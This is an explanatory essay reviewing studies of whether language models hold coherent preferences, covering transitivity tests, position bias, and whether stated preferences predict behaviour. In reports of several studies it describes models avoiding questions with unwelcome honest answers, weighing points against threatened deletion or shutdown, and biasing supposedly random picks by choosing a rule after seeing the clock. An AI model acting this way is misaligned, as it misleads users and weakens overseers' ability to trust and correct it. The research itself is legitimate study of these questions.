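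The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about. After a random start, a program therefore picked pairs whose order was still in doubt. In most experiments, Mazeika and colleagues put each question ten times with the outcomes in one order and ten times in the other, and pooled the answers. They then fitted a random utility model of a type that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility varies from one answer to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is:

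P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

The function Φ turns the gap between the two averages, relative to the variation, into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. Under this model, individual answers can form a cycle, but the averages always form a ranking because they are numbers.

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models. The more capable ones chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. Cycles became rarer too, and in the largest models their probability was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense" and report finding the utilities inside the networks.

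Utilities also fit the choices of newer models well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven of them, and the utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Wang and colleagues, whose models have to carry out the tasks they choose, also found fewer cycles in more capable models. Part of that trend arose because models with a strong position bias cycled more.

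A model that flipped a coin for every answer would cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of three answers are cycles. A model that had one ranking and followed it 90% of the time on each pair would cycle in 9% of triples, and one that followed it 99% of the time would cycle in just under 1%. So a rate below 1% is what we would expect from one ranking with very little noise, and the fall in cycles may largely reflect the same change as the rise in decisiveness.

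The rate also depends on the task. When models judged which of two long answers to a question was better, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) recorded cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. We can't tell from these rates alone whether the models were careless, changed their standards between questions or had genuinely cyclic preferences.

### The adviser's three classrooms

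Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a student, Jim, who offers his adviser a choice between two meeting places three times a week. She picks the alumni centre (A) over the library (B) 20 times out of 30, the library over the coffee shop (C) 20 times out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times out of 30. Jim begins to doubt that she is rational.

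In fact she always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day:

| Day | Her ranking | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| Friday | C, A, B | yes | no | yes |

Each row is a consistent ranking, but each of the last three columns contains two yeses. If the three days are equally likely, the pooled choices form a cycle in which each option is chosen over the next with probability 2/3.

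If Jim asked her one question on each of three randomly chosen days, her answers would form a cycle a third of the time, which is more often than if she flipped a coin for each answer. A dealer could even take money from her by offering one swap a day for a cent, although her preferences are never cyclic. So a money pump, which is supposed to detect cyclic preferences, can also work on a system whose ranking changes between trades.

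There is a limit to what changing rankings can explain. No ranking can put A over B, B over C and C over A all at once, so each ranking has at most two yeses in its row. However often the adviser uses each ranking, the average number of yeses is therefore at most two. That average is the sum of the three probabilities, so:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

If all three probabilities exceed 2/3, their sum exceeds 2 and no mixture of rankings can produce them.

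Choices can also exceed this limit when the majorities don't form a cycle. Another student's adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These majorities fit the ranking A, B, C. But she picks C over A 30% of the time, and 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 is 2.1. If each of her choices followed some ranking, she would have to pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Her choices therefore don't fit any mixture of rankings, though they do fit a single ranking followed imperfectly. The reverse is true of Jim's adviser, whose choices fit a mixture but no single ranking.

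### How much can noise explain?

Researchers who suspect that a model's cyclic choices are noise around a single ranking usually check for stochastic transitivity, a version of transitivity for probabilities. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) defines three strengths of it. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least 50% of the time, the moderate form more than 70%, and the strong form at least 80%.

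If every option has a fixed score, and the noise added to each score is independent and follows the same distribution, the higher-scoring of any two options is chosen more than half the time. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) prove this in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* by noting that the difference between two such noise terms is as likely to be positive as negative. Since the scores can be ranked from highest to lowest, the majority choices can't form a cycle.

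They can cycle if the noise differs between options. Makhijani and Ugander give the example of four dice with unusual faces:

- A: 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0
- B: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3
- C: 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2
- D: 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1

Die A beats die B with probability 2/3, and B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A with the same probability. Yet each throw of all four dice ranks them from highest to lowest. The dice can be correctly described either as four noisy scores or as a mixture of rankings.

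The simplest version of Thurstone's model gives every option the same amount of noise, but the version that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each outcome its own variance. In this version, the outcome with the higher average utility still wins more often, so majority choices follow a single ranking and can't form a cycle. The result in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) implies that the model guarantees moderate stochastic transitivity, but it can violate the strong form. Suppose A has an average utility of 3 and B an average of 2, both with almost no variation, while C has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A beats B practically every time, and B beats C 84% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would then require A to beat C practically every time, but A does so only 93% of the time, because C's utility varies enough to sometimes exceed A's.

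### Jokes, victims, cities and isotopes

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the strong form in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, to compare every pair of items in four sets of 50. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more inhabitants, and which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. Each question was asked in four wordings and with the items in both orders, using random letters to label them.

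Chawla and colleagues estimated how much intransitivity noise alone would cause. They scored each item by its average win rate, fitted a rule that turned the gap between two scores into a probability, and used it to simulate 1,000 sets of answers. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the real answers violated strong stochastic transitivity by significantly more than the simulated ones. The same was true when they analysed one wording and one order at a time, so a simple position bias can't be the whole explanation.

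GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, more often chose to sacrifice a male athlete than a male executive, and more often the executive than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. These choices form a majority cycle. If the cycle reflects the model's true probabilities, neither equal noise nor the unequal noise allowed by Mazeika and colleagues can explain it.

Most of the evidence is less dramatic, and a statistically significant difference can be very small. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the average violation exceeded the simulated one by 0.02 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. The simulation also assumes that gaps in average win rate track gaps in the underlying scores, which works best as an approximation when the scores are close together. The rejected hypothesis is equal noise around one ranking.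 Chawla and colleagues class the work of Mazeika and colleagues under this hypothesis, but unequal noise can break the strong form too.

The letters may have caused some violations as well. According to the paper's appendix, the program drew two letters for each pair of items and kept them for every repetition. A model that leans towards certain letters would then favour a joke in one pair because of its letter, and might not favour the same joke in the next pair. Chawla and colleagues did not test for this separately.

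Instead of one noisy ranking, Chawla and colleagues propose a mixture of up to five rankings. For each answer, the model draws one of these rankings. With some probability, it then picks either item with equal chance. Otherwise, it picks item i over item j with probability e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ), where θ is an item's score in the drawn ranking. Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to four fifths of the pairs and used it to predict the answers to the rest. A chance effect of how the options were lettered in one pair would not help to predict another, so this test provides better evidence than the rejection of a single ranking.

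The mixture matched or beat a single ranking in most combinations. It helped most with the car dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all with jokes and cities, although the fits to jokes and cities also contained several rankings for most models. In 8 of the 28 combinations, the fit put almost all its weight on one ranking. The violations of strong stochastic transitivity were significant in those eight too, so something other than a mixture of rankings must have caused them.

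Some of the rankings for the car dilemmas make moral sense. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking that protected children and pregnant women at the expense of executives and criminals. Answers from human volunteers split into three rankings, and the most common, with 59% of the weight, resembled Gemma's. Another, with 26%, protected doctors, executives and people who obeyed the law. The volunteers' answers may have split because different people held different views, but a model's answers all come from one network. Chawla and colleagues call a model whose answers split this way a "parliament of thoughts", but say they mean only that it behaves as if it had several rankings.

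### Is Denver bigger than Dallas?

The cities are the most instructive part of the experiment because they have one correct order, and the models weren't asked which they liked better. Yet four of the seven models gave answers that fitted several rankings. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the nineteenth-largest city in the country, forty-first out of 50 in its main ranking but third in two others, which together had 41% of the weight.

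This model probably has unreliable information about Denver's size and uses different pieces of it on different occasions, rather than having conflicting values about the city. Chawla and colleagues accept this, and describe the mixtures for cities and isotopes as structured confusion and those for jokes and car dilemmas as a plurality of values. But the statistics look the same in both cases, and the descriptions differ because of what the questions were about.

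A cycle in answers about policies or accidents might therefore come from confusion too. Someone who prefers whichever policy saves more lives, but keeps changing her estimates, will give inconsistent answers even though she still wants the same thing. To tell whether a model's answers are inconsistent for the same reason, a researcher would have to ask it about the facts separately.

Consistent answers need not reveal preferences either. Gemma 4 31B's answers about the size of cities fitted a single ranking. We could fit Thurstone's model to them, give New York a higher "utility" than Boston and predict further answers accurately, but these utilities would represent estimates of size. Likewise, utilities that predict 94% of a model's choices between outcomes need not measure how much it cares about those outcomes.

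### Which is morally worse?

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models, most of them larger than those Chawla and colleagues studied: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. They gave each model pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and had it answer "1" or "2" to say which was worse. In each description, someone violates one of seven moral principles. For example, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, or an American ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans.

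Wasson and colleagues used six groups of situations, ranging from the most to the least severe. Each group had seven situations, which form 21 pairs. They presented each group in two orders to five models, producing 60 sets of choices. They measured each choice from the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its first token, with reasoning switched off, rather than by asking repeatedly.

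In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted a single ranking of the seven situations. The model followed that ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2. A mixture of rankings could explain 13 sets.

Far more sets passed than chance would produce, 36 of the 60, though Wasson and colleagues stress how many failed. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of 21 answers, about 1 in 416, fit a ranking. If the models had chosen at random, probably none of the sets would have passed.

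But many of the rankings depended on the order of presentation. Swapping "Situation 1" and "Situation 2" changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. Llama 4's choices in the fifth group fitted a ranking in both orders, but the two rankings were almost exact opposites, because in 20 of the 21 pairs it chose the same position whichever situation was there. A position bias alone can produce a complete ranking if every pair is shown in the order of some fixed list. So some of the 36 successes may reflect the layout of the questions more than any ranking the model has. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in both orders for three of its six groups.

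### Orderly on average

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets. For four of the five models, the averages fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, much as most people do. Gemini's averages fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 separate sets did.

This can happen because averaging preserves mixtures and can also create them. If two sets of choices each fit a mixture of rankings, their average does too, because the mixtures can be combined. But two sets that fit no mixture can also have an average that fits one. Suppose a model always picks A over B, B over C and C over A in one set, and always makes the opposite choices in the other. Each set is a perfect cycle, but the average probability is 0.5 for every pair, which fits a mixture and looks like indifference.

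For three of the four models, the averaged ranking matched none of the separate ones. Wasson and colleagues say this of all four, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as the one it gave for the fourth group in both orders. GPT-5.2's average may therefore reflect a real tendency, while Gemini's doesn't describe any of the groups it came from.

Mazeika and colleagues also average over the two orders. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A whether that was the money or the car. It picked the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both when they lowered it to $1,000. They argue that the model picks A when it is indifferent, so averaging to 50% records its attitude correctly. The utilities also fitted much better after averaging.

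The example is convincing for GPT-4o and the car because GPT-4o dropped the habit once the sums differed enough. The average alone would not be convincing, because a model that always picks the same letter and a truly neutral model both end up near 50%, as *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) points out. Telling them apart requires changing the options, as Mazeika and colleagues did here, or allowing a neutral answer. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared answers with and without a neutral option and found a marked ranking of countries when the model had to take a side.

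Averaging over contexts has a similar problem. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version barely changed when they varied the language, wording or option labels, or put a long software task before the question. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries shifts with its deployment context. If so, an average over deployments would combine different rankings, much as Jim combined his adviser's Mondays and Fridays.

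### Why the two papers disagree about mixtures

Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures of rankings often predict a model's answers better than one ranking does, while Wasson and colleagues found that mixtures explain fewer than a quarter of the sets they studied. Both can be true because a mixture can predict better than a single ranking and still be wrong.

Chawla and colleagues tested which of two descriptions fit the data better. Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture of rankings could produce the exact probabilities, with almost no margin for error. Suppose a model picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.999, and A over C with probability 0.99. It almost always follows the ranking A, B, C, but its probabilities of picking A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 2.008, and the most a mixture of rankings can produce is 2. Of the eight sets in which a model decisively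 followed one ranking, at least three failed the mixture test, so failing it is weak evidence of disorder.

The data differed as well. Chawla and colleagues fitted each mixture to answers pooled over four wordings and both orders, and pooling can itself make a mixture fit. Two of the wordings for the jokes told the model that it was a professional comedian, so some of the rankings in a mixture might belong to different prompts. They repeated the transitivity test for each wording and order separately, but did not refit the mixtures that way.

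Their models also wrote out their answers, in some cases after reasoning, whereas Wasson and colleagues used the first token without reasoning. Andrews cites a study by Tak and others (2026) in which models that used extra reasoning followed the axioms of choice, including transitivity, substantially better. Many of the violations in the moral choices might disappear if the models could reason first. No one has yet applied both methods to the same model and questions, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

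### People and other animals

Psychologists have argued about the same problem for decades. In 1969 Amos Tversky had people choose between every pair from a set of five gambles, 20 times per pair, and counted one gamble as preferred to another if they chose it more than half the time. His paper became the standard evidence that people's preferences can be intransitive. By his criterion, though, Jim's adviser would also count as having intransitive preferences.

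Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested whether a mixture of rankings could explain the choices in his data and in more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found violations in roughly 5% of tests, about as many as chance would produce. They conclude that the preferences in these studies were generally transitive but varied over time.

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) found that Llama 2 and Llama 3 generally chose transitively, and that violations occurred only in the versions trained for chat. Comparing the 13 sets out of 60 in the moral study with the human results is unfair to the models, because the models took a stricter test. Twenty answers from a person give only a rough estimate of a probability, so a statistical test has to allow for small violations. A researcher can read a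 model's probabilities almost exactly and count a violation of less than one percentage point. Nobody can measure a person's probabilities that precisely, so we don't know how many people would pass the test that Wasson and colleagues gave the models.

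## Do a model's measured preferences predict what it does?

When Mazeika and colleagues ask a language model to choose between a kayak and some other outcome, they don't carry out its choice. The answer has no consequences for the model, so it may only reflect what people tend to say about kayaks. Economists distrust hypothetical answers even from people, who often say they would pay more for something than they actually do. Many experimenters therefore pick one of a participant's choices at random and carry it out. Participants don't know in advance which choice will be picked, so they have a reason to take every one seriously.

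A language model can't keep a reward, so Wang and colleagues give its choices consequences by making it do the task it picks. If it chooses a list of 160 temperatures to convert, it then has to convert them all.

That gives the choice a consequence, but the consequence matters to a model only if it isn't indifferent between the tasks, which is what we want to find out. Nothing that happens after the choice can influence it. In the longest tasks, Wang and colleagues stopped each model after 300 tokens, reasoning that it didn't know about the cutoff when it chose. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) stopped its models even earlier, once they had named a task and briefly justified the choice.

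The difference between these choices and the one about the kayak is therefore the prompt, which gives the model reason to expect that it will have to do whatever it picks. Wang and colleagues report what models choose when they have to do the task they pick, but not what the same models choose from the same pairs with no work attached, so we don't know whether that expectation affects the choice.

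The choices are still informative. A model that picks the shorter list does less work, whatever its reasons. Models often recognise when someone is testing them, but Wang and colleagues point out that it's far from obvious which of two ordinary tasks a tester would want them to pick.

### Short lists and free time

Wang and colleagues tested twenty models from ten companies. In one experiment, a model chose between a list of items and a list twice as long. Some lists consisted of tedious tasks (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically or writing Roman numerals), and others of creative ones, such as writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. At the same length of output, models were usually more likely to choose the shorter list when the work was tedious, so a preference for writing less does not fully explain their choices.

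The gap between tedious and creative work was wider in more capable models. The correlation between this gap and capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. It was 0.58 among the nine that never reason first, which could be due to chance in so small a group.

In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from people on the website Quora, but 20 were based on the models' own writing. Wang and colleagues told the models to write about anything they wanted, then had a language model come up with questions that might have prompted the results. An essay on fungi, for example, became a question about what was so special about fungi. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to any other kind. Explanations of concepts and troubleshooting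 came next, while requests for recommendations and ethical judgements ranked low with all twenty models. The gap between the most and least popular kinds was typically wide enough that a model would choose the most popular 97% of the time.

"Leisure" may be too strong a word for this. The question about fungi could also count as a request to explain a concept, which was already a popular kind of question. A language model also wrote all the leisure questions, and the models generally preferred well-written questions. Wang and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by having the writer imitate real Quora questions, including their bad grammar, but some difference in quality may have remained. Still, what models wrote when free to write anything predicted which questions they chose to answer, even though these are two different kinds of behaviour.

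The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. If two questions were alike in every other respect that Wang and colleagues rated, a model would choose the one with the unwelcome answer only about 14% of the time. The aversion depended on the model's own judgement of whether the answer would be unwelcome, even when other models disagreed.

Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. Sycophancy usually means telling users what they want to hear, and they suggest that training has hidden it, so that a model now avoids the subject instead of flattering the user. But in ordinary use the model has to answer the question it gets, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would then be less honest. The model may also be avoiding questions that it finds hard to answer tactfully.

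The third experiment used office tasks from nine sectors of the economy. Scientific and technical work was popular and real estate was not, though the models agreed less about jobs than about questions. What the models did with free time also depended on the set-up. When they could only write, another model described 84% of their essays as "contemplative". When they had a computer terminal and web access, they did things the essays would not have predicted: Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

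### Is a position bias incoherent?

More capable models also had fewer cycles in these experiments. For questions, the correlation between capability and the probability of a cycle was −0.67. Wang and colleagues then removed the six models with the strongest position bias, which would pick their favoured position about 76% of the time or more between otherwise equal options. The correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation weakened from −0.65 to −0.43, a value that could be due to chance. For office tasks, removing seven such models left a correlation of −0.25, which could also be due to chance.

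Wang and colleagues think the figures for all twenty models are more representative. They argue that it shouldn't matter whether cycles come from position bias or an inconsistent utility function, because the models "are incoherent either way".

A model that always picks option A cycles as often as a model that flips a coin, because the tasks come in random order. If Wang and colleagues shuffled the order and asked again, different triples would form cycles. The model has no ranking of the tasks, not even a circular one, only a consistent disposition to pick A.

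Wang and colleagues are right for someone who wants to rely on the choices, because a dealer who controls the order of the options can lead such a model through a cycle of choices, whatever the cause. But the cause is crucial to whether the model has cyclic preferences. Wang and colleagues accept this elsewhere in their analysis, since they subtract the effect of position before they calculate how strongly a model favours one task over another.

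Position bias is hard to treat as a preference, because its direction changes with the type of choice. Mistral Large leaned towards the second of two questions, but it would have chosen the first of two equally attractive office tasks about 98% of the time. The trend in cycles for questions probably reflects some growth in consistency, but for office tasks it may mostly reflect the loss of position bias.

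### Did anyone train for this?

Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that the aims of training don't easily explain them. Companies want models to do boring work, and often reward them for it. No obvious part of training would make a model averse to real estate. The preference for leisure questions is also strange in models trained to help people with practical problems.

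These preferences may be an unintended result of training. Books and web forums contain many complaints about dull chores and few about inventing metaphors. A network that has learned to write like the people complaining might give its Assistant character the same tastes, and since companies train on similar text, their models would end up with similar preferences. Other preferences seem easier to explain because they roughly match what developers want. Models avoided harmful questions and favoured those where a good answer could help a great deal.

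To find out where a preference comes from, researchers would need to compare a finished model with its base model, the network before post-training. Wang and colleagues say they had no access to base models. Meta has published one for Llama 3.1 8B, the least capable model in their study, but base models are poor at following instructions, so the experiment would need a different design.

### Would it rather do neither?

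Someone who picks the shorter of two dull lists may not want to do either. Anthropic allows for this in the tests it reports in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. According to the blog post *do llms have stable preferences*, the tests for Claude 4 included an opt-out, which Anthropic gave a rating of zero, so a negative rating means the model would rather skip the task.

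Anthropic's tests cover only its own models, and they cover fewer kinds of preference than those of Wang and colleagues, who list five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 liked creative and narrative tasks more than earlier Claude models did. That fits the results on metaphors and crossword clues, but it doesn't show how other companies' models would choose.

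*Social Priors* (2026) describes a design that combines the two approaches. A model must do the task it picks but can also opt out, and the same task appears with different beneficiaries, such as a user who needs the result or nobody at all. This could separate two explanations of the aversion to tedium. If a model avoids alphabetising a list only when nobody will read it, the aversion is to pointless work rather than to alphabetising itself, which the model would avoid in every case.

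### Three points or deletion

If a model has preferences about itself, it should give up something to avoid what it dislikes, and more to avoid something worse. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested this with a game. The model's goal is to get as many points as possible, and it picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many. Picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown or reduced computing power, at a level from 0 to 10. Another version has no penalty, and picking 2 earns free time.

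Some models behaved as if they were weighing the points against the penalty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the three points until the risk of deletion reached 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up points at the slightest risk of deletion but ignored the threat of shutdown. Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models with six consequences each and found coherent trade-offs in 5 of the 48 combinations, weak ones in 17 and none in 26. They concluded that current systems lack unified preferences.

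Five is probably too low. To count as coherent, a model's share of 3s had to move in only one direction as the level rose. When the penalty was a restriction on its capabilities, GPT-4o's share varied by 90 percentage points across the levels, but the result still counted as weak because the share didn't move steadily. Each share came from only 50 runs, so a reversal could occur by chance. If a model's true probability of picking 3 fell from 50% at one level to 45% at the next, the observed share would rise more than a quarter of the time, and that one reversal would keep the result from counting as coherent.

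The 26 combinations with no trade-off are also hard to interpret. The prompt told the models to maximise their points, so a model that always picks 3 is consistently following its instructions. The threat of deletion also wasn't real, and a model that treats it as part of a game has no reason to give up points, whatever it would do about a real threat. The results count against the idea that models trade everything off on one scale, but they can't show that the models have no preferences.

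### Working harder for a better cause

People often try harder when they care about the result. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether this was also true of the seven models whose choices they had predicted well. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese, supposedly for a competition. It was told that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of its own ranking. Three language models acted as judges and compared the entries without seeing which outcome was at stake.

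They used the same method to compare other changes to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the work |
|---|---|
| an appeal to work hard, rather than none | 76.8% |
| "world-class" writer, rather than "skilled" | 61.2% |
| high-ranked outcome, rather than low-ranked | 51.2% |
| harmful outcome, rather than none | 40.5% |

The appeal to work hard clearly improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the high-ranked outcome clearly improved it in none. Large differences in utility had no more effect than small ones, and a promise to save a thousand lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the method used to measure these preferences doesn't detect desires that motivate a model.

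That is a strong result, but the last row of the table complicates it by showing that the models did worse work for harmful causes. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that models had probably learned in training to oppose, and they treat the effect as a response to a cue. But if a speechwriter wrote sloppy speeches for politicians she despised, we would say she was acting on a preference. Zhou and Ackerman also discarded outright refusals before making the comparison, which removed the strongest reactions.

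In three of the four groups of outcomes, even the low-ranked outcomes were good, because they involved saving people or animals. A model might do ordinary work for any decent cause and rank the causes only when someone asks. In a discussion of the paper, *do llms have desires*, a commenter doubted that an essay competition could convincingly put lives at stake. The reply was that a prompt that emphasised the stakes more would also reveal to the model what the experimenters hoped to see.

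In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a similar split within a single study. They had five leading models rank potential donation recipients, once by choosing between pairs and once by listing them in order. The two rankings nearly matched. When a user asked which of two recipients to donate to, each model's advice closely followed its own ranking, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98.

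This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are almost the same question. The refusals are better evidence. All five models more often refused to give advice about recipients they had ranked low, although nobody had told them to act on their preferences.

Slama and colleagues then had the models answer yes-or-no questions about short passages, telling them that each correct answer would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to a recipient they favoured, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern. The model with the clearest effect was 89.5% accurate for its favourite recipients and 88.9% accurate for its least favoured. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks involving web research or computer security, but they ran too few trials to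 detect a small one.

They offer two explanations. Training to be helpful may overwhelm a model's preferences whenever a user needs a correct answer. Or the rankings may be learned associations, strong enough to settle a choice between two names but too weak to affect much else. If the first explanation is right, the preferences might reappear in a model with less helpfulness training, so repeating the experiment at several stages of post-training would be useful.

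### "It depends"

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the values models endorse with the choices they make in particular cases. They asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them in pairs, and then to decide what to do in 3,000 moral dilemmas in which the values conflicted. The dilemmas were hypothetical, so these choices reveal preferences in a weaker sense than choices between tasks that the model then has to do.

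When the models had to pick one option every time, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely, and for Llama 3.1 405B it was about 0.2. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values in the abstract, and left those answers out of the ranking. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7. Its earlier ranking had included many comparisons on which it had no firm preference.

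But when the models could also answer "depends" in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Many models chose a neutral answer so often that the second ranking was based on only a few cases, so the drop doesn't show that they acted against their values. The figure of 0.7 has a similar limitation, because it uses only the comparisons in which the model chose a side. Whether a model appears to act on its stated values therefore depends on how researchers count "it depends", which is often the most sensible reply to a question about truthfulness and privacy.

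### Pick one at random

So far, a model's stated preferences seem to predict its other statements but little else about its behaviour. But Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that these preferences can influence what a model does even when the user has asked it to ignore them.

In one experiment, models rated 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a group of friends in Los Angeles couldn't agree on what to do the next day and asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random. GPT-5.5 tended to pick the activities it had rated highly, with a correlation of 0.82 between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it.

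Betley and colleagues then gave GPT-5.5 a clock that showed the time to a millionth of a second. The model could have fixed a rule in advance, such as choosing the first activity if the last digit was even and the second if it was odd, but it often chose the rule after seeing the time. The correlation was still 0.53. Claude Opus 4.7 also chose its rule after seeing the time when deciding between climbing Mount Baldy, which it had rated 73, and going to a nightclub, which it had rated 20.5. It used different rules on two runs, and both selected the mountain. When GPT-5.5 had a tool that returned heads or tails, its correlation fell to 0.14.

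The ratings might reflect what the model thinks is good for the friends rather than what it likes. Betley and colleagues collected separate ratings of how much each activity would benefit the user. The model's own preferences usually explained its picks better, but the two sets of ratings were too similar for the researchers to rule out the other explanation.

In a smaller, exploratory experiment, models were told to send bitcoin to a named recipient with a tool that always returned an error. Models made more attempts before giving up when they had said they liked the recipient, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is some evidence that a model's preferences can affect its effort.

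### Choosing and doing well

Most of these results make sense together if preferences affect what a model chooses to do much more than how well it does it. A model chooses between courses of action when it picks a task, recommends a charity, refuses to help or gives up on a bitcoin transfer. The quality of an essay depends on hundreds of choices between words, none of which is a choice between causes. Poor work for harmful causes is an exception, unless we count it as a partial refusal.

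A rival explanation is that a measurement predicts behaviour best when the two are alike. Psychologists have found that people's specific intentions predict what they do better than their broad character traits. Freedman and Toni (2026) give an example with language models in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each described by four qualities such as safety and durability. A simple formula fitted to a model's past choices predicted 80.4% of its choices between new pairs. The quality the model named as most important matched the one with the most weight in the formula only 61% of the time, so its past choices were a better guide to its later choices than its explanations.

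Both explanations fit the donation advice, which was close to the original question and was also a choice. The bitcoin experiment supports the first, because rating a donation is not much like retrying a failed payment. But the experiment covered few recipients, and Betley and colleagues had removed refusals, so it isn't conclusive.

A better test would repeat the writing competition but let each model revise its entry as often as it liked before submitting. The model would then choose when to stop, as it did with the failed payments. If models revised more for the outcomes they had ranked highly, their preferences would be affecting their effort in a way that a single draft doesn't allow. If they stopped after the same number of drafts whether the prize was a thousand lives or nothing, Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion would be much harder to dispute.

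## Is there anything inside a language model that does the preferring?

Anyone who reads the list program's code can see that nothing in it ranks the rooms. Some developers also publish their language models, but a model's file contains billions of unlabelled numbers, and reading them all wouldn't show whether some of them work together to rank the options.

We could tell the first fruit program, which stored rules, from the second, which stored a number for each fruit, by editing them. Researchers now try something similar with language models. They look for a quantity inside the network that behaves like the fruit numbers, then change it to see whether the model's choices change too.

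### Reading a score and changing it

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the list has 5,376 numbers.

A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the totals match something they have already measured, such as the utilities fitted to a model's choices, and then test the formula on new cases. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights 3 and −1. A task with activations 2 and 1 would score 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, and a task with activations 1 and 4 would score 3 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −1.

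The weights also define a direction, and steering means moving the activations in that direction while the network is running. If we add 3 and −1 to the second task's activations, they become 4 and 3, and the task's score rises from −1 to 9. The later layers then use the altered activations, and researchers check whether the output changes.

Mazeika and colleagues trained probes of this kind to predict the utilities they had fitted to models' choices between outcomes. In larger models, the probes' accuracy came closer to that of the fitted utilities, and the researchers concluded that the networks contain representations of utility. But a probe can predict choices without finding anything in the model that evaluates outcomes. If a model nearly always picks outcomes in which people are saved, the probe can predict its choices just by detecting whether an outcome involves saving people.

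### A score for a single task

Gilg and colleagues designed their study to tell these two cases apart. Their three conditions are that an evaluative representation should predict the model's choices, that it should shift when the model's evaluation shifts, and that interfering with it should change the choice. They tested Gemma 3 27B and the larger Qwen 3.5 122B.

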